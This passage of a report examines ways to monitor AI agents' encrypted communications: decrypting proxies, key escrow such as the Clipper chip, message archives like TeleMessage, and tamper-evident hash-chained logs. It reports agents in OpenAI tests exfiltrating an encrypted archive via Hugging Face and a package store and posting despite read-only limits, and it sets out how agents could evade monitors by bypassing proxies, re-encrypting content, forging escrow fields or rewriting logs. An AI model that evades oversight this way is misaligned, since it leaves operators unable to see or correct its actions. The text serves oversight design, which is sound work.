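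In *NIST*, a 2024 discussion on the IETF's mailing list, Preuß Mattsson argued that any visibility has to come from the endpoints, with strict limits on what data it exposes. Handing over keys fits this principle better than interception. It would also let an agent keep checking the real server directly. The harness could send each connection's key to the operator's monitor, which would detect a missing or wrong key because the traffic would not decrypt. An agent therefore could not make its traffic look harmless by supplying a false key. However, the monitor would be reading a copy of the traffic, so it could detect a leak but not stop it.

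### Products that break when protocols change

An interception product has to handle every new version of the protocols it relays. In February 2017, Google's Chrome browser began offering TLS 1.3. A proxy that supported only TLS 1.2 should have replied with that version, and the browser would have accepted it. Blue Coat's proxy instead dropped the connection. Team Poppyseed report that almost a third of the 50,000 Chromebooks in Montgomery County's public schools went offline, and that Google turned TLS 1.3 off again by default the next day. Blue Coat made the only network device that Durumeric and colleagues had given an A, so good settings did not protect its customers from this fault.

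The change delayed better encryption for Chrome users who had never bought a Blue Coat product. Interception products can harm people other than their buyers in this way each time a new protocol is introduced.

Connections failed again in April 2024, when Chrome turned on a post-quantum key exchange by default. Post-quantum encryption should withstand attacks by future quantum computers, but the new keys made the browser's opening message too long for a single network packet. Some servers and security devices had always expected one packet, and they broke off the connection.

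A proxy can also remove the protection of post-quantum encryption without interrupting the connection. The laptop's connection to the proxy may use post-quantum encryption while the proxy's connection to the website does not, and the laptop cannot detect this. Waked and colleagues found a similar problem with TLS versions. Most of the devices they tested used TLS 1.2 with the browser even when the connection to the website used an older version.

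Companies that stayed on TLS 1.2 to keep passive decryption are running out of time. According to Stanger, no version before TLS 1.3 will get post-quantum encryption, and US government systems must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. He also reports that 87% of organisations that adopted TLS 1.3 had to change their network architecture. The IETF is considering a draft, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2025), under which TLS 1.2 would also lose the key exchange that passive decryption relies on. An inspection requirement that works only with today's encryption could therefore become impossible to meet, or could keep companies on weaker encryption so they can comply.

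### Decrypting proxies in agent sandboxes

Several tools, including OpenAI's Codex, already use interception to control coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the commands that Codex runs have no network access by default. An operator who allows access can turn on a proxy that limits these commands to approved websites. The rules cover any script or program that a command starts, so they would apply to the five hundred requests that the sub-agent's script made to the supplier.

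The proxy can enforce a list of approved sites without decrypting traffic, because it can see which site a program is trying to reach. It needs decryption to enforce rules about what the agent does there. For example, Codex's read-only mode permits web requests that fetch information but blocks those that submit it. The type of request is encrypted, so according to OpenAI's documentation, this mode requires decryption and blocks encrypted web connections without it. Decryption is otherwise off by default.

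*Codex CLI MITM Hooks* describes more detailed rules that OpenAI added in May 2026. An operator can let an agent read from one part of a website and write to another, and the proxy blocks any other request to that site. The proxy can also remove any access token the agent puts in a request and insert one the agent has never seen. This is a security benefit of interception, since the agent can't leak a token it doesn't have.

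The proxy does not give the operator a readable copy of what the agent sends. Its new rules can check the type of request, the web address and the headers, but not the website's replies. OpenAI has left rules about the body of a message for a later release. If a faulty agent pasted the customer list into the supplier's enquiry form, read-only mode would stop it because submitting a form is normally a write request. A rule that allowed enquiries would let the list through, because it could not check the body of the message.

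An agent could also leak the list in read-only mode. It could search the supplier's website for a customer's name, which would put the name in the web address of an ordinary read request. The operator could restrict which addresses are permitted, but only if it knew in advance which searches the work required. Read-only permission is a weak guarantee, as OpenAI's agents showed when they found a way to post on the German wiki.

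Agents may also be able to bypass the proxy. On Linux, Coder's *httpjail*, another sandbox tool, uses the operating system to force a program's traffic through its proxy. On a Mac, it can only set a proxy preference, which its documentation warns some programs may ignore. An agent that can write programs could write one that ignores it too. On a Mac, the tool would therefore help with faulty agents but not with one trying to avoid inspection.

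### One sandbox or a whole office

The risk of interception depends a good deal on how many programs trust the added root certificate. The table compares a certificate that every computer in an office trusts with one that only programs in an agent's sandbox trust.

| Failure | Trusted across an office | Trusted only in one sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the proxy's private key | The thief can impersonate any website to every computer | The thief can deceive only the programs in the sandbox |
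| The vendor puts the same key in every copy | Customers can impersonate websites to one another's employees | Customers can impersonate websites to one another's agents |
| The proxy accepts forged certificates | Every employee may send passwords to an impostor | The agent may send passwords to an impostor or act on a forged page |
| The proxy falls behind on ciphers and protocols | Everyone's connections become weaker or fail | The agent's connections become weaker or fail |
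| The certificate outlasts the product | Computers may go on trusting it for years | It disappears when the operator deletes the sandbox |

A sandbox greatly reduces the damage from a stolen key. Codex also avoids the Superfish flaw, because its proxy creates its own certificate authority on the user's computer. The proxy keeps the private key in a folder there, which the agent should not be able to read. If several sandboxes share one authority, an agent with the key might be able to impersonate websites to the others.

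The sandbox does not ensure that the proxy checks certificates properly or keeps its encryption up to date. These 2017 failures therefore apply fully to the sandbox, though they affect fewer users.

Trust in the sandbox's certificate can also spread beyond the sandbox. Some programs ignore the certificate until someone configures them separately, so an operator may be tempted to make the whole computer trust it. *KeyClaw*, a local proxy for Claude Code and Codex, tells people who want to use it with other tools to add its certificate to the operating system's store. Every program that uses that store, including the employee's own browser, will then trust the proxy's certificate authority. An operator should instead configure each tool inside the sandbox, although this takes longer.

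For the same reason, a rule that required companies to decrypt all traffic on their networks would create much more risk than one that applied only to agents' sandboxes. The broader rule would expose employees' medical and banking details to monitor agents the company could have isolated.

### Content that stays unreadable

Interception removes only the outer layer of encryption. If the manufacturer intercepted the connection between Codex and OpenAI, the main agent's instructions to the sub-agent would still be encrypted, because only OpenAI has the key to them. Interception also would not reveal the contents of the end-to-end encrypted messages that Chapman proposes, or of the stolen archive that OpenAI's agents encrypted before they uploaded it to Hugging Face.

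An operator could configure the proxy to block anything it can't read. That would stop Codex's sub-agents from receiving their tasks, so the operator would have to use a model that still sends tasks in readable form. Well-encrypted files are hard to tell apart from compressed files, which agents need for downloading software packages, because both look random. The proxy can try to unpack each compressed file and reject those that fail, but an agent could put an encrypted file inside a valid compressed one, so the proxy would also have to recognise every legitimate kind of file inside. Some researchers want to avoid this problem by having the sender prove that a message obeys a rule, without decrypting it for the overseer.

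For agents that encrypt their own files, the list of approved websites is more useful than decryption. It restricts where traffic can go, so an agent can't get around it by encrypting the content again. It fails if the agent can pass information through an approved site, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did with the package store.

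## Depositing keys with a third party

Key escrow lets an investigator read a message later, whereas a proxy can only inspect it while it is passing through. The endpoints encrypt their messages as usual, but a third party holds a copy of the decryption key and releases it to anyone with legal authority. The US government tried to introduce key escrow for telephone calls in the 1990s, and people still cite that attempt in arguments about government access to encrypted messages.

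### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted its calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T, his employer at the time, to adopt it. The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

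Two telephones with Clipper chips agreed on a new 80-bit session key for each call. Before the conversation began, each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF).

| Part of the LEAF | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The session key, encrypted with the sending chip's own key | 80 bits | Lets investigators decrypt the call |
| The chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells investigators which chip's key to request |
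| A checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip reject a false LEAF |

The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key", which was the same in every Clipper chip. An eavesdropper therefore couldn't read even the serial number.

Each chip's own key was permanent. A computer in a secure room generated it, wrote it to the chip and split it into two components, one for NIST and one for a division of the Treasury. The computer chose one component at random and made the other by comparing the first with the key bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. If the key were 1011 and the random component 0110, the other would be 1101. Comparing the two components in the same way gives back the key. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning, an outside reviewer of the programme, and Smid, its manager, describes the method.

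Neither agency could learn anything about the key from its component alone, because every possible key was still equally likely. Cutting the key in half would have been much weaker, because each agency would have known 40 of the 80 bits and needed to guess only the other 40.

Denning and Smid set out how a wiretap would work:

1. Investigators obtain a court order, and the telephone company sends the suspect's calls to their monitoring site.
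2. A special computer at the site uses the family key to decrypt the LEAF and displays the chip's serial number.
3. The investigators send both agencies the serial number, their legal authority and its duration. A government lawyer confirms that the wiretap is lawful.
4. At each agency, two officers open a safe that neither can open alone. They copy the component to a floppy disk and carry it to the monitoring site.
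5. The computer combines the components into the chip's key, recovers the session key of each call and decrypts both sides of the conversation.
6. By the time the court order expires, the investigators erase the chip's key and notify both agencies.

No single official could obtain a key under these rules. But the investigators' computer combined the components into a key that could decrypt any recorded call from that telephone. Only audits and the rules on erasing keys prevented investigators from decrypting calls outside the dates of the court order. When Denning and Smid wrote in mid-1994, the agencies had not yet released any keys for a real investigation.

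### A checksum that was too short

Clipper's cipher was strong, so a criminal might have wanted to use it without sending a valid LEAF. To prevent this, a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a LEAF with a valid checksum. The checksum was the only test, because the receiving chip did not have the sender's key and so could not confirm that the LEAF contained the right session key or even a real serial number.

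The NSA gave Blaze sample cards with a related chip that used the same check. He found that the chip rejected a valid LEAF if he changed any single bit. However, a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random blocks on its own chip until one passed, then send that block to the other side. The receiving chip would accept the call, but investigators would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

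Denning and Smid put the average search at 42 minutes, which means the card tested about 26 blocks a second. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the time, so a 32-bit checksum would have raised it to 42 × 65,536 minutes, or about five years.

The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers and that the 28-minute wait given in Blaze's draft was too long for a telephone call. It also said that government researchers had known of the weakness and accepted it. Denning and Smid added that later cards could lock up after too many false blocks.

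These were reasonable answers for telephones, though the attack could still have worked for email. But NIST also said that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different device or encrypt the call a second time. This is a more serious problem for escrow than the one Blaze found, because a second layer of encryption takes no special skill and a longer checksum would not prevent it.

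### Few buyers

Clipper was voluntary, so the government tried to create a market by buying the first devices itself. In a letter and briefing to the White House, Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, described a plan to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million, probably using a fund of assets seized from criminals. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with the chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone devices by early 1996, including models without Clipper. The government was the only large customer. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* reports that most of the devices the government bought stayed in storage, unopened, for more than ten years.

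One reason was the price. Each device cost over $1,000, and Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the price of a programmed chip alone as $26. Encryption software was becoming almost free. Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, which had spread around the world. Buyers had little reason to pay more for a device when the government had announced that it could decrypt their communications.

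The government had more influence over manufacturers, because companies needed a licence to export strong encryption. It offered easier export for products with escrow, and after Clipper failed it kept proposing new versions under the name "key recovery". It gave up around 2000 and relaxed the export rules. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute. They conclude that industry made the decisive argument, which was that escrow would hold back American technology companies' growth abroad. Blaze also thinks escrow would have failed even without his discovery, because of its cost and the danger of keeping so many keys in one database.

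The police managed better without escrow than they had predicted. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps. According to an official count cited by Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often get the plaintext from one of the computers involved. But the largest messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption after 2010, so the count is a poor guide to how much evidence encryption hides today.

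### The case against escrow, and the replies

Two reports by largely the same group of security researchers contain the main technical case against escrow. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the American proposals of the time. The group met again after the FBI's director and the British prime minister called for access to encrypted messages, and produced *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). The second report uses the term "exceptional access" for escrow and any other built-in way for an authorised outsider to read encrypted data.

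In 1996, when anyone with a pair of clips could listen to most telephone calls, the National Research Council noted that escrowed encryption offers more protection than no encryption but less than the same encryption without escrow. Supporters of escrow can cite the first comparison, but the second is the relevant one for AI agents because TLS already protects most of their connections.

Forward secrecy depends on destroying each connection's key after use, but escrow requires someone to keep the ability to decrypt. In a common design, the sender encrypts the session key twice, once for the recipient and once with the escrow agent's public key, and attaches both copies to the message. Anyone who ever obtains the matching private key can decrypt every recorded message sent this way. The 2015 report concludes that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy.

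An escrow agent could limit the damage from a theft by changing its key every month and destroying each old key after a year. A thief would then get about a year of messages instead of all of them. Destroying keys sooner would expose fewer messages, but it would also reduce how far back investigators could look.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested a way around this in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018). A messaging company usually tells each user's app which people belong to a conversation. Under a warrant, the company could silently add an investigator to the list, and the apps would encrypt each new message for the investigator as well. Nobody would deposit keys, and earlier messages would remain secret, which answers much of the objection about forward secrecy. But the app would have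 to hide the extra member from its users, so they could no longer rely on it to tell them who was reading their messages. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among those who objected on these grounds in 2019.

Escrow can also make forgery possible. Many systems use the same session key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has changed it, so a third party with that key can forge messages as well as read them. The escrow agent could reduce this risk by giving investigators only the decrypted text, but its own staff, or anyone who broke into its systems, could still forge messages.

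Key escrow is complex to operate. For each request, an escrow agent would have to identify the officer, check the court order, find the right user and data, confirm the dates, recover the key, convert the result to the required format, send it securely and record each step. American rules in 1997 allowed two hours for this, at any time of day. More than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies could have made requests. Abelson and colleagues argued that mistakes and fraudulent requests were inevitable at this scale, and that nobody had experience of running such a system securely. An impostor who obtained one officer's signature key could use it to request many other keys.

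Clipper supports part of this argument. The NSA had some of the best cryptographers in the world, yet one researcher with a sample card found a flaw in its design. The flaw made wiretaps unreliable but didn't expose users to eavesdroppers, so it is weak evidence for that more serious danger. Export controls are better evidence. They required weaker encryption in products for foreign customers, and Abelson and colleagues describe security holes in TLS that code written to comply with them was still causing about two decades later.

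In 2018, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. It neither endorsed nor rejected exceptional access, but proposed eight questions for judging a particular scheme, including whether the scheme would give investigators what they need at the necessary speed and scale, how it would affect security, who would pay and how it would work internationally. Supporters can fairly say that schemes vary in complexity and that critics should assess each one separately. The 2015 report is largely consistent with this, since it calls for governments to publish concrete technical requirements that outsiders can test. Clipper would do poorly on the first of the eight questions because criminals could choose not to buy it.

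Before Clipper's launch, FBI Director William Sessions told the White House that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device and that a compromise of the list could allow unauthorised access. The government responded by splitting each key between two agencies. If each agency had a 1% chance of losing its list to a thief in any year, and the two risks were independent, the chance of both lists being stolen in the same year would be one in 10,000. But if the computer that combines the components had its own 1% risk of compromise, the total risk would be slightly more than 1%. Splitting the keys therefore provides the full benefit only if that computer is also very secure.

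Supporters also argue that companies already protect equally valuable keys, such as those that sign software updates. A thief with a signing key could send malicious software to millions of people. The comparison is good, but companies can keep a signing key offline and use it rarely, which would be hard for an escrow agent that must answer thousands of police forces within hours. Thieves have also stolen signing keys, and the Stuxnet malware used some taken from legitimate companies.

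**Conflicting jurisdictions.** If an American and a Chinese company exchange encrypted messages, both governments may demand the keys. Abelson and colleagues doubted that the two governments could agree on one escrow agent, and asked whether German and French organisations would use a system that gave the US government access to their data. They thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. International agreements are one possible answer. An agreement between Britain and the United States lets police in either country request data directly from companies in the other, but it does not help if the company can't decrypt the data.

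A dispute between Britain and Apple supports much of this concern. In early 2025, newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that only customers could decrypt. Apple responded in February by withdrawing that form of encryption from new British customers, which left them with less security. The US government, a close ally, objected to the order, and in August its director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October, newspapers reported a new order that covered only British users.

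The European Commission published a roadmap on lawful access to data in June 2025. The Commission did not choose a method for reading encrypted messages, and it scheduled a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. It wants methods that also protect cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but that goal does not specify a design researchers can test. Other European proposals would scan messages on the user's device before encryption, so nobody would have to deposit keys.

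### Access systems that attackers used

No government has run a large escrow system long enough to show how often thieves would get the keys. There is more evidence about lawful-intercept systems, which telephone companies use to copy particular customers' calls under a court order. Failures of these systems show what can happen to a built-in access function, but they are only indirect evidence about escrow because the systems do not store users' decryption keys.

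In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used such a system at Vodafone Greece to listen to about 100 people for ten months, including the prime minister and the ministers of defence and justice. *The Athens Affair* (Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, 2007) explains that Vodafone's telephone switches could copy calls, although the company had not bought the software for managing lawful wiretaps. The intruders installed hidden software that turned this function on and sent the copies to prepaid mobile phones. Without the management software, Vodafone had no list of authorised wiretaps to compare with the calls its switches were copying. It discovered the intrusion only after a change to the hidden software interfered with text messages.

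The case suggests that an access function can be dangerous even when nobody has a legitimate use for it. Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA also found security problems in every switch it tested that manufacturers had built to meet American wiretapping rules. They also describe apparent abuse by insiders at Telecom Italia, who enabled wiretaps on about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

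The largest recent case involves Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that US officials link to the Chinese government. In 2024, officials found that the group had broken into several American telephone and internet companies. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

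The hackers therefore obtained information about lawful surveillance that could reveal to a foreign government which of its spies the FBI was watching. Nothing in the statement indicates that they entered the networks through the lawful-intercept systems or used those systems to listen to calls, so it does not support the common claim that wiretapping rules gave the Salt Typhoon hackers their way in. In December 2024, CISA advised people at high risk of such spying to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

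Theft of escrowed keys would be worse in one respect, because a stolen key can also decrypt calls recorded years earlier, whereas the intruders in Athens could listen only while their software was running. But a thief with a key still has to get the encrypted traffic from somewhere else. That would be easier for a foreign intelligence service that already records large amounts of internet traffic than for an ordinary criminal.

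### Company keys for company agents

The arguments against key escrow mainly concern governments that want secret access to other people's messages. An operator that wants to read messages between its own agents has a much easier task, because it owns both endpoints and can obtain the keys without a third party.

Companies have done something similar with employees' files for decades. In the 1990s, a product called Entrust let an administrator open any employee's encrypted files, even after the employee had left. A business version of Pretty Good Privacy could attach a copy of each session key that only the employer could decrypt. Abelson and colleagues had few objections to this kind of recovery by companies. The people involved usually know each other, the company decides when to destroy old keys, and nobody has to respond within two hours or hide the recovery from the user.

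"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) found almost no business reason to recover the keys to communications, as opposed to stored files. If two people lose the key to a call, they can start another one. But an operator of AI agents may need to know months later why a sub-agent deleted a file, and the answer may be in a message that existed only briefly. A company that uses Codex can't recover such a message itself, because OpenAI holds the keys.

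The 1997 report also advised against depositing signature keys. A user who loses one can get a replacement, and anyone with a copy can impersonate the owner. The advice matters for designs such as Chapman's, in which an agent's identifier contains its public key. The operator of such an agent should deposit only the keys that decrypt its messages. If the operator also deposited the signature key, a court could not be sure which holder had signed an order for pumps.

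### How many keys a fleet would produce

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each opens 500 encrypted connections on a working day, as many as the script in the earlier example needed to check pump prices. The fleet opens 10,000 × 500 = 5 million connections a day, or 1.25 billion over 250 working days, each with its own session key. The table shows how the number of deposited keys and the damage from a theft depend on what the company deposits.

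| What the company deposits | Keys after a year | What a thief can decrypt with one key |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole fleet | 1 | All 1.25 billion connections |
| One key for each agent | 10,000 | One agent's 125,000 connections |
| One key for each connection | 1.25 billion | One connection |

Storing the keys would be easy. A 256-bit key takes 32 bytes, and another 32 bytes could record the agent and the time, so a year's archive of 1.25 billion keys would take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Protecting the archive would be hard because a thief could carry all of it away just as easily.

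These figures count one key for each connection. The real number could be much higher, because a TLS connection uses several related keys and some messaging systems replace their keys during a conversation. If every agent also started 20 sub-agents a day, each with its own key, the company would have 50 million more keys after a year.

To avoid keeping a large archive, the company could encrypt each session key with a single company key and attach it to the message. But Abelson and colleagues considered this one of the least robust designs, because anyone who steals the company key can unlock every session key. They recommended using neither very few keys nor very many, since having few keys exposes more data with each request, while having many requires more frequent requests and a more complicated system.

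A national deposit would be far larger. Ten million agents working at the same rate would create 5 billion session keys a day. In 1997, Abelson and colleagues estimated that a worldwide system might have to cover hundreds of billions of keys by 2000; these agents would create 200 billion in 40 working days. A year's keys would take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks. They would unlock the customer lists, passwords and contracts of every company that had to take part, whereas a company archive exposes only that company and the people it deals with.

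### What a deposited key would not reveal

Escrow is useful when an investigator already suspects someone. The Clipper procedure started with a court order for a particular telephone line and included no way to identify suspicious calls. During the Hugging Face attack, an escrow agent would have had time to deliver a key, but nobody was asking for one, and the messages were already readable.

A faulty agent would not normally tamper with the escrow software, so investigators could use the deposited key to trace the fault. An agent hiding a message could first encrypt it with its own key, as NIST expected determined criminals to do. The deposited key would then remove only the outer layer of encryption, as TLS interception does.

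Two cooperating agents might avoid escrow even more easily than Clipper's users could. A Clipper chip enforced escrow on its own user because the manufacturer had sealed it against tampering. Agents usually encrypt in software, and an agent that can write programs can write a version of that software that attaches a false key, while its partner runs a version that accepts it. A gateway between the agents could check that each message has an escrow field. To check that the field contains the right key, the gateway would need to be able to decrypt the message, which would make it as valuable a target for attackers as the escrow agent.

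An operator could stop its agents from using their own encryption software by letting them communicate only through a program they can't change. The program could deposit the key, but the operator would also have to store the encrypted messages for the key to be useful. Since the program handles every message before encrypting it, saving the unencrypted messages would often be simpler.

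## Keeping a readable copy of every message

An operator that controls its agents' machines can save each message there, before the sender encrypts it or after the receiver decrypts it. Nobody has to intercept a connection or deposit a key. US financial regulators have long required brokers to keep copies of their business messages, but bank employees moved to channels that nobody was recording, as did the agents in OpenAI's package store.

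### Brokers' records and private phones

The American rule is a federal regulation, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. It requires a broker to keep the original of every communication it receives and a copy of every one it sends, including internal memos, if the communication relates to its "business as such". The broker must keep these records for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. An electronic archive must either prevent anyone from rewriting or erasing records, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion so that the firm can recreate the original.

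This duty applies on any device, so it covers a text message about a trade sent from a trader's private phone. The firms' archives, however, recorded only the systems they had approved. JPMorgan's brokerage business admitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm had preserved none of these messages. The practice was firm-wide and open, and the supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules took part.

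JPMorgan paid $200 million in December 2021, and many more cases followed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, received $75 million of JPMorgan's payment (CFTC, 2021).

| Period | SEC penalties | CFTC penalties |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (JPMorgan) | $125 million | $75 million |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion | $710 million |
| October 2023 to September 2024 | More than $600 million, from more than 70 firms | About $121 million, from eight firms |
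| Running total | $2.3 billion in 95 actions since October 2021 | More than $1.23 billion from 28 institutions, December 2021 to December 2024 |

The 2022 figures come from ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022), and those for the year to September 2024 come from the annual enforcement reports of the SEC (2024) and the CFTC (2024). The two running totals add up to about $3.5 billion, close to the "nearly $3.6 billion" in Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the SEC found unapproved messaging at almost every level of seniority. At many firms, nearly everyone whose messages the SEC sampled had used unapproved channels.

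The SEC last announced a group of these cases in January 2025, against nine investment advisers and three brokers (Nicholson, *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*). Its new leadership has since criticised the campaign, and the agency says the cases identified no direct harm to investors (statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). This is weak evidence that no investors were directly harmed, because the firms had not kept the messages that might have shown it. But the penalties don't show that better records would have protected anyone, or that employees have gone back to approved systems.

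SIFMA, the trade association for the firms that pay for the archives, told the SEC in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) that the rules cause "massive over-retention" and extraordinary costs. The rules' vague phrase "business as such" probably contributes, since a firm that isn't sure whether a message counts will keep it. By July 2026, the SEC's agenda for October included a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

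The missing messages were not in the archives, so the SEC found them by checking what individual employees had sent. An operator of agents could similarly compare everything that left an agent's machine with what reached the log from time to time. The operator has an advantage over a bank, because an agent in a sandbox has no private phone and the operator can block most other routes. But an approved service may still carry messages, as OpenAI's package store did, so an inspection requirement should cover everything an agent sends or writes, not just its approved message channels.

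Recording can also fail on approved systems. In 2024, the CFTC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $200 million after billions of orders failed to reach its surveillance systems. It also fined Toronto-Dominion Bank $4 million for not monitoring some communications by hundreds of employees over five years. An operator could detect such a gap by sending test messages through each channel and checking whether they appear in the log.

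### The TeleMessage archive

TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat that sent a copy of each message to an archive. The modified Signal became widely known in May 2025, after a photograph showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using it at a cabinet meeting.

In *Despite misleading marketing*, Lee (2025) used the published Android code to determine how the archiving worked. Signal's encryption protected a message until it reached the phone, where the app decrypted it for the user to read. The modified app then queued a copy and sent it to TeleMessage's server, which forwarded it to a destination the customer chose, such as an email server. Customers who used Microsoft 365 collected their messages only once a day, so the server had to hold up to a day's messages for them.

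TeleMessage's server received messages in plaintext, although the company advertised "End-to-End encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive". An anonymous intruder broke in within 15 to 20 minutes, according to *How the knock-off Signal app used by Trump officials got hacked* (Lee, 2025). Anyone who opened a particular web address on the archive server received a roughly 150-megabyte snapshot of the server's memory. The snapshots contained readable Signal, Telegram and WhatsApp messages, along with usernames, passwords and private keys. The intruder used some of the passwords to log in and obtain a list of what appeared to be 747 employees of US Customs and Border Protection.

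404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* reports that the intruder did not get messages from Waltz or other cabinet members. Some of the stolen data related to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A second intruder broke in within days, and TeleMessage suspended the service. *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* (Lee, 2025) reports that Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked data, later released thousands of snapshots. Lee analyzed them and found that TeleMessage's hundreds of customers included JPMorgan, the bank that had paid the first large penalty for unrecorded messages.

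Neither intruder had to break Signal's encryption, because the app had already decrypted the messages and sent readable copies elsewhere. People who wrote to TeleMessage users were exposed too, and those using ordinary Signal couldn't tell that the other person's app made copies. Any readable log creates some of this risk, but TeleMessage could have avoided most of it by encrypting each copy on the phone so that only the customer could decrypt it.

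AI agents' records have leaked in a similar way. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people connect to their messaging accounts. Krebs (2026) quotes a security researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw servers exposed online, from which an intruder could download months of private messages and attachments. The intruder could also change what the agent's owner saw, for example by filtering out messages, so an operator should not rely on the agent's own display to check what the agent has done.

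### Encrypting the log

A safer log uses the public and private keys described earlier. For each entry, the harness creates a new key, encrypts the entry with it, and encrypts that key with the operator's public key. It sends the encrypted entry and the encrypted key to the archive, then deletes the unencrypted key. The operator keeps the matching private key on a computer with no network connection. Anyone who breaks into the archive gets only encrypted text. An investigator who needs an entry takes a copy of it to the offline computer to decrypt it.

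Some WhatsApp messages on TeleMessage's server had this structure, though Lee had not discovered why. Their text was unreadable, but the snapshot still showed the time of each message and the names and phone numbers of its sender and recipient. An operator that wants to protect these details has to encrypt them too, which makes the log harder to search. Lee also found private keys in the snapshots but did not learn what they were for. If the key that decrypts the entries is on the archive server, encryption does not protect them from someone who can read the server's memory.

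If the operator keeps the decryption key offline, a monitor can't read the encrypted log in real time. The operator can instead let the monitor read each message before the harness encrypts it, or keep recent entries readable for a short time. If only the last two days are readable, someone who steals a three-year log can read only two days of messages. The offline key is also worth stealing, so the operator should replace it regularly, as an escrow agent would.

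### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Encryption doesn't stop anyone from deleting or replacing an entry. Storage that allows new entries but blocks changes helps prevent this, as long as the agent can't obtain an administrator's password for it. A hash chain can reveal changes even if someone gets past these controls.

A hash is a short number calculated from a longer text. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Suppose a log has three entries, LOGIN, SEND and QUIT. To calculate each entry's hash, a toy hash chain could add up the positions of the entry's letters in the alphabet, add three times the previous hash, and keep the last two digits.

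| Entry | Letter total | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIN | 57 | 3 × 0 + 57 = 57 | 57 |
| SEND | 42 | 3 × 57 + 42 = 213 | 13 |
| QUIT | 67 | 3 × 13 + 67 = 106 | 06 |

Suppose an agent later changes SEND to READ, which has a letter total of 28. The second hash becomes 99 and the third becomes 64. The agent can recalculate both so that the log looks consistent, but an auditor who saved the original final hash, 06, will see that the log has changed. An agent could cheat this toy version by changing SEND to ENDS, which has the same letter total. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes have 256 binary digits, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

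The protection works only if somebody keeps the latest hash where the agent can't change it. If the harness sends that hash to an outside auditor every minute, an agent that takes over the log can rewrite at most the last minute without contradicting a saved hash. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the computer keeping the log may falsify it, and show how others can check it. Without those checks, changes can go unnoticed. The machines that submit entries pass the log's signed hashes to auditors, who must compare them because the computer could show each auditor a different history.

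Checking a simple chain is slow because the auditor has to work through every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. With four entries, the log combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one hash and those of entries 3 and 4 into another, then combines these two into a hash for the whole log. To check entry 3, the auditor needs only that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree.

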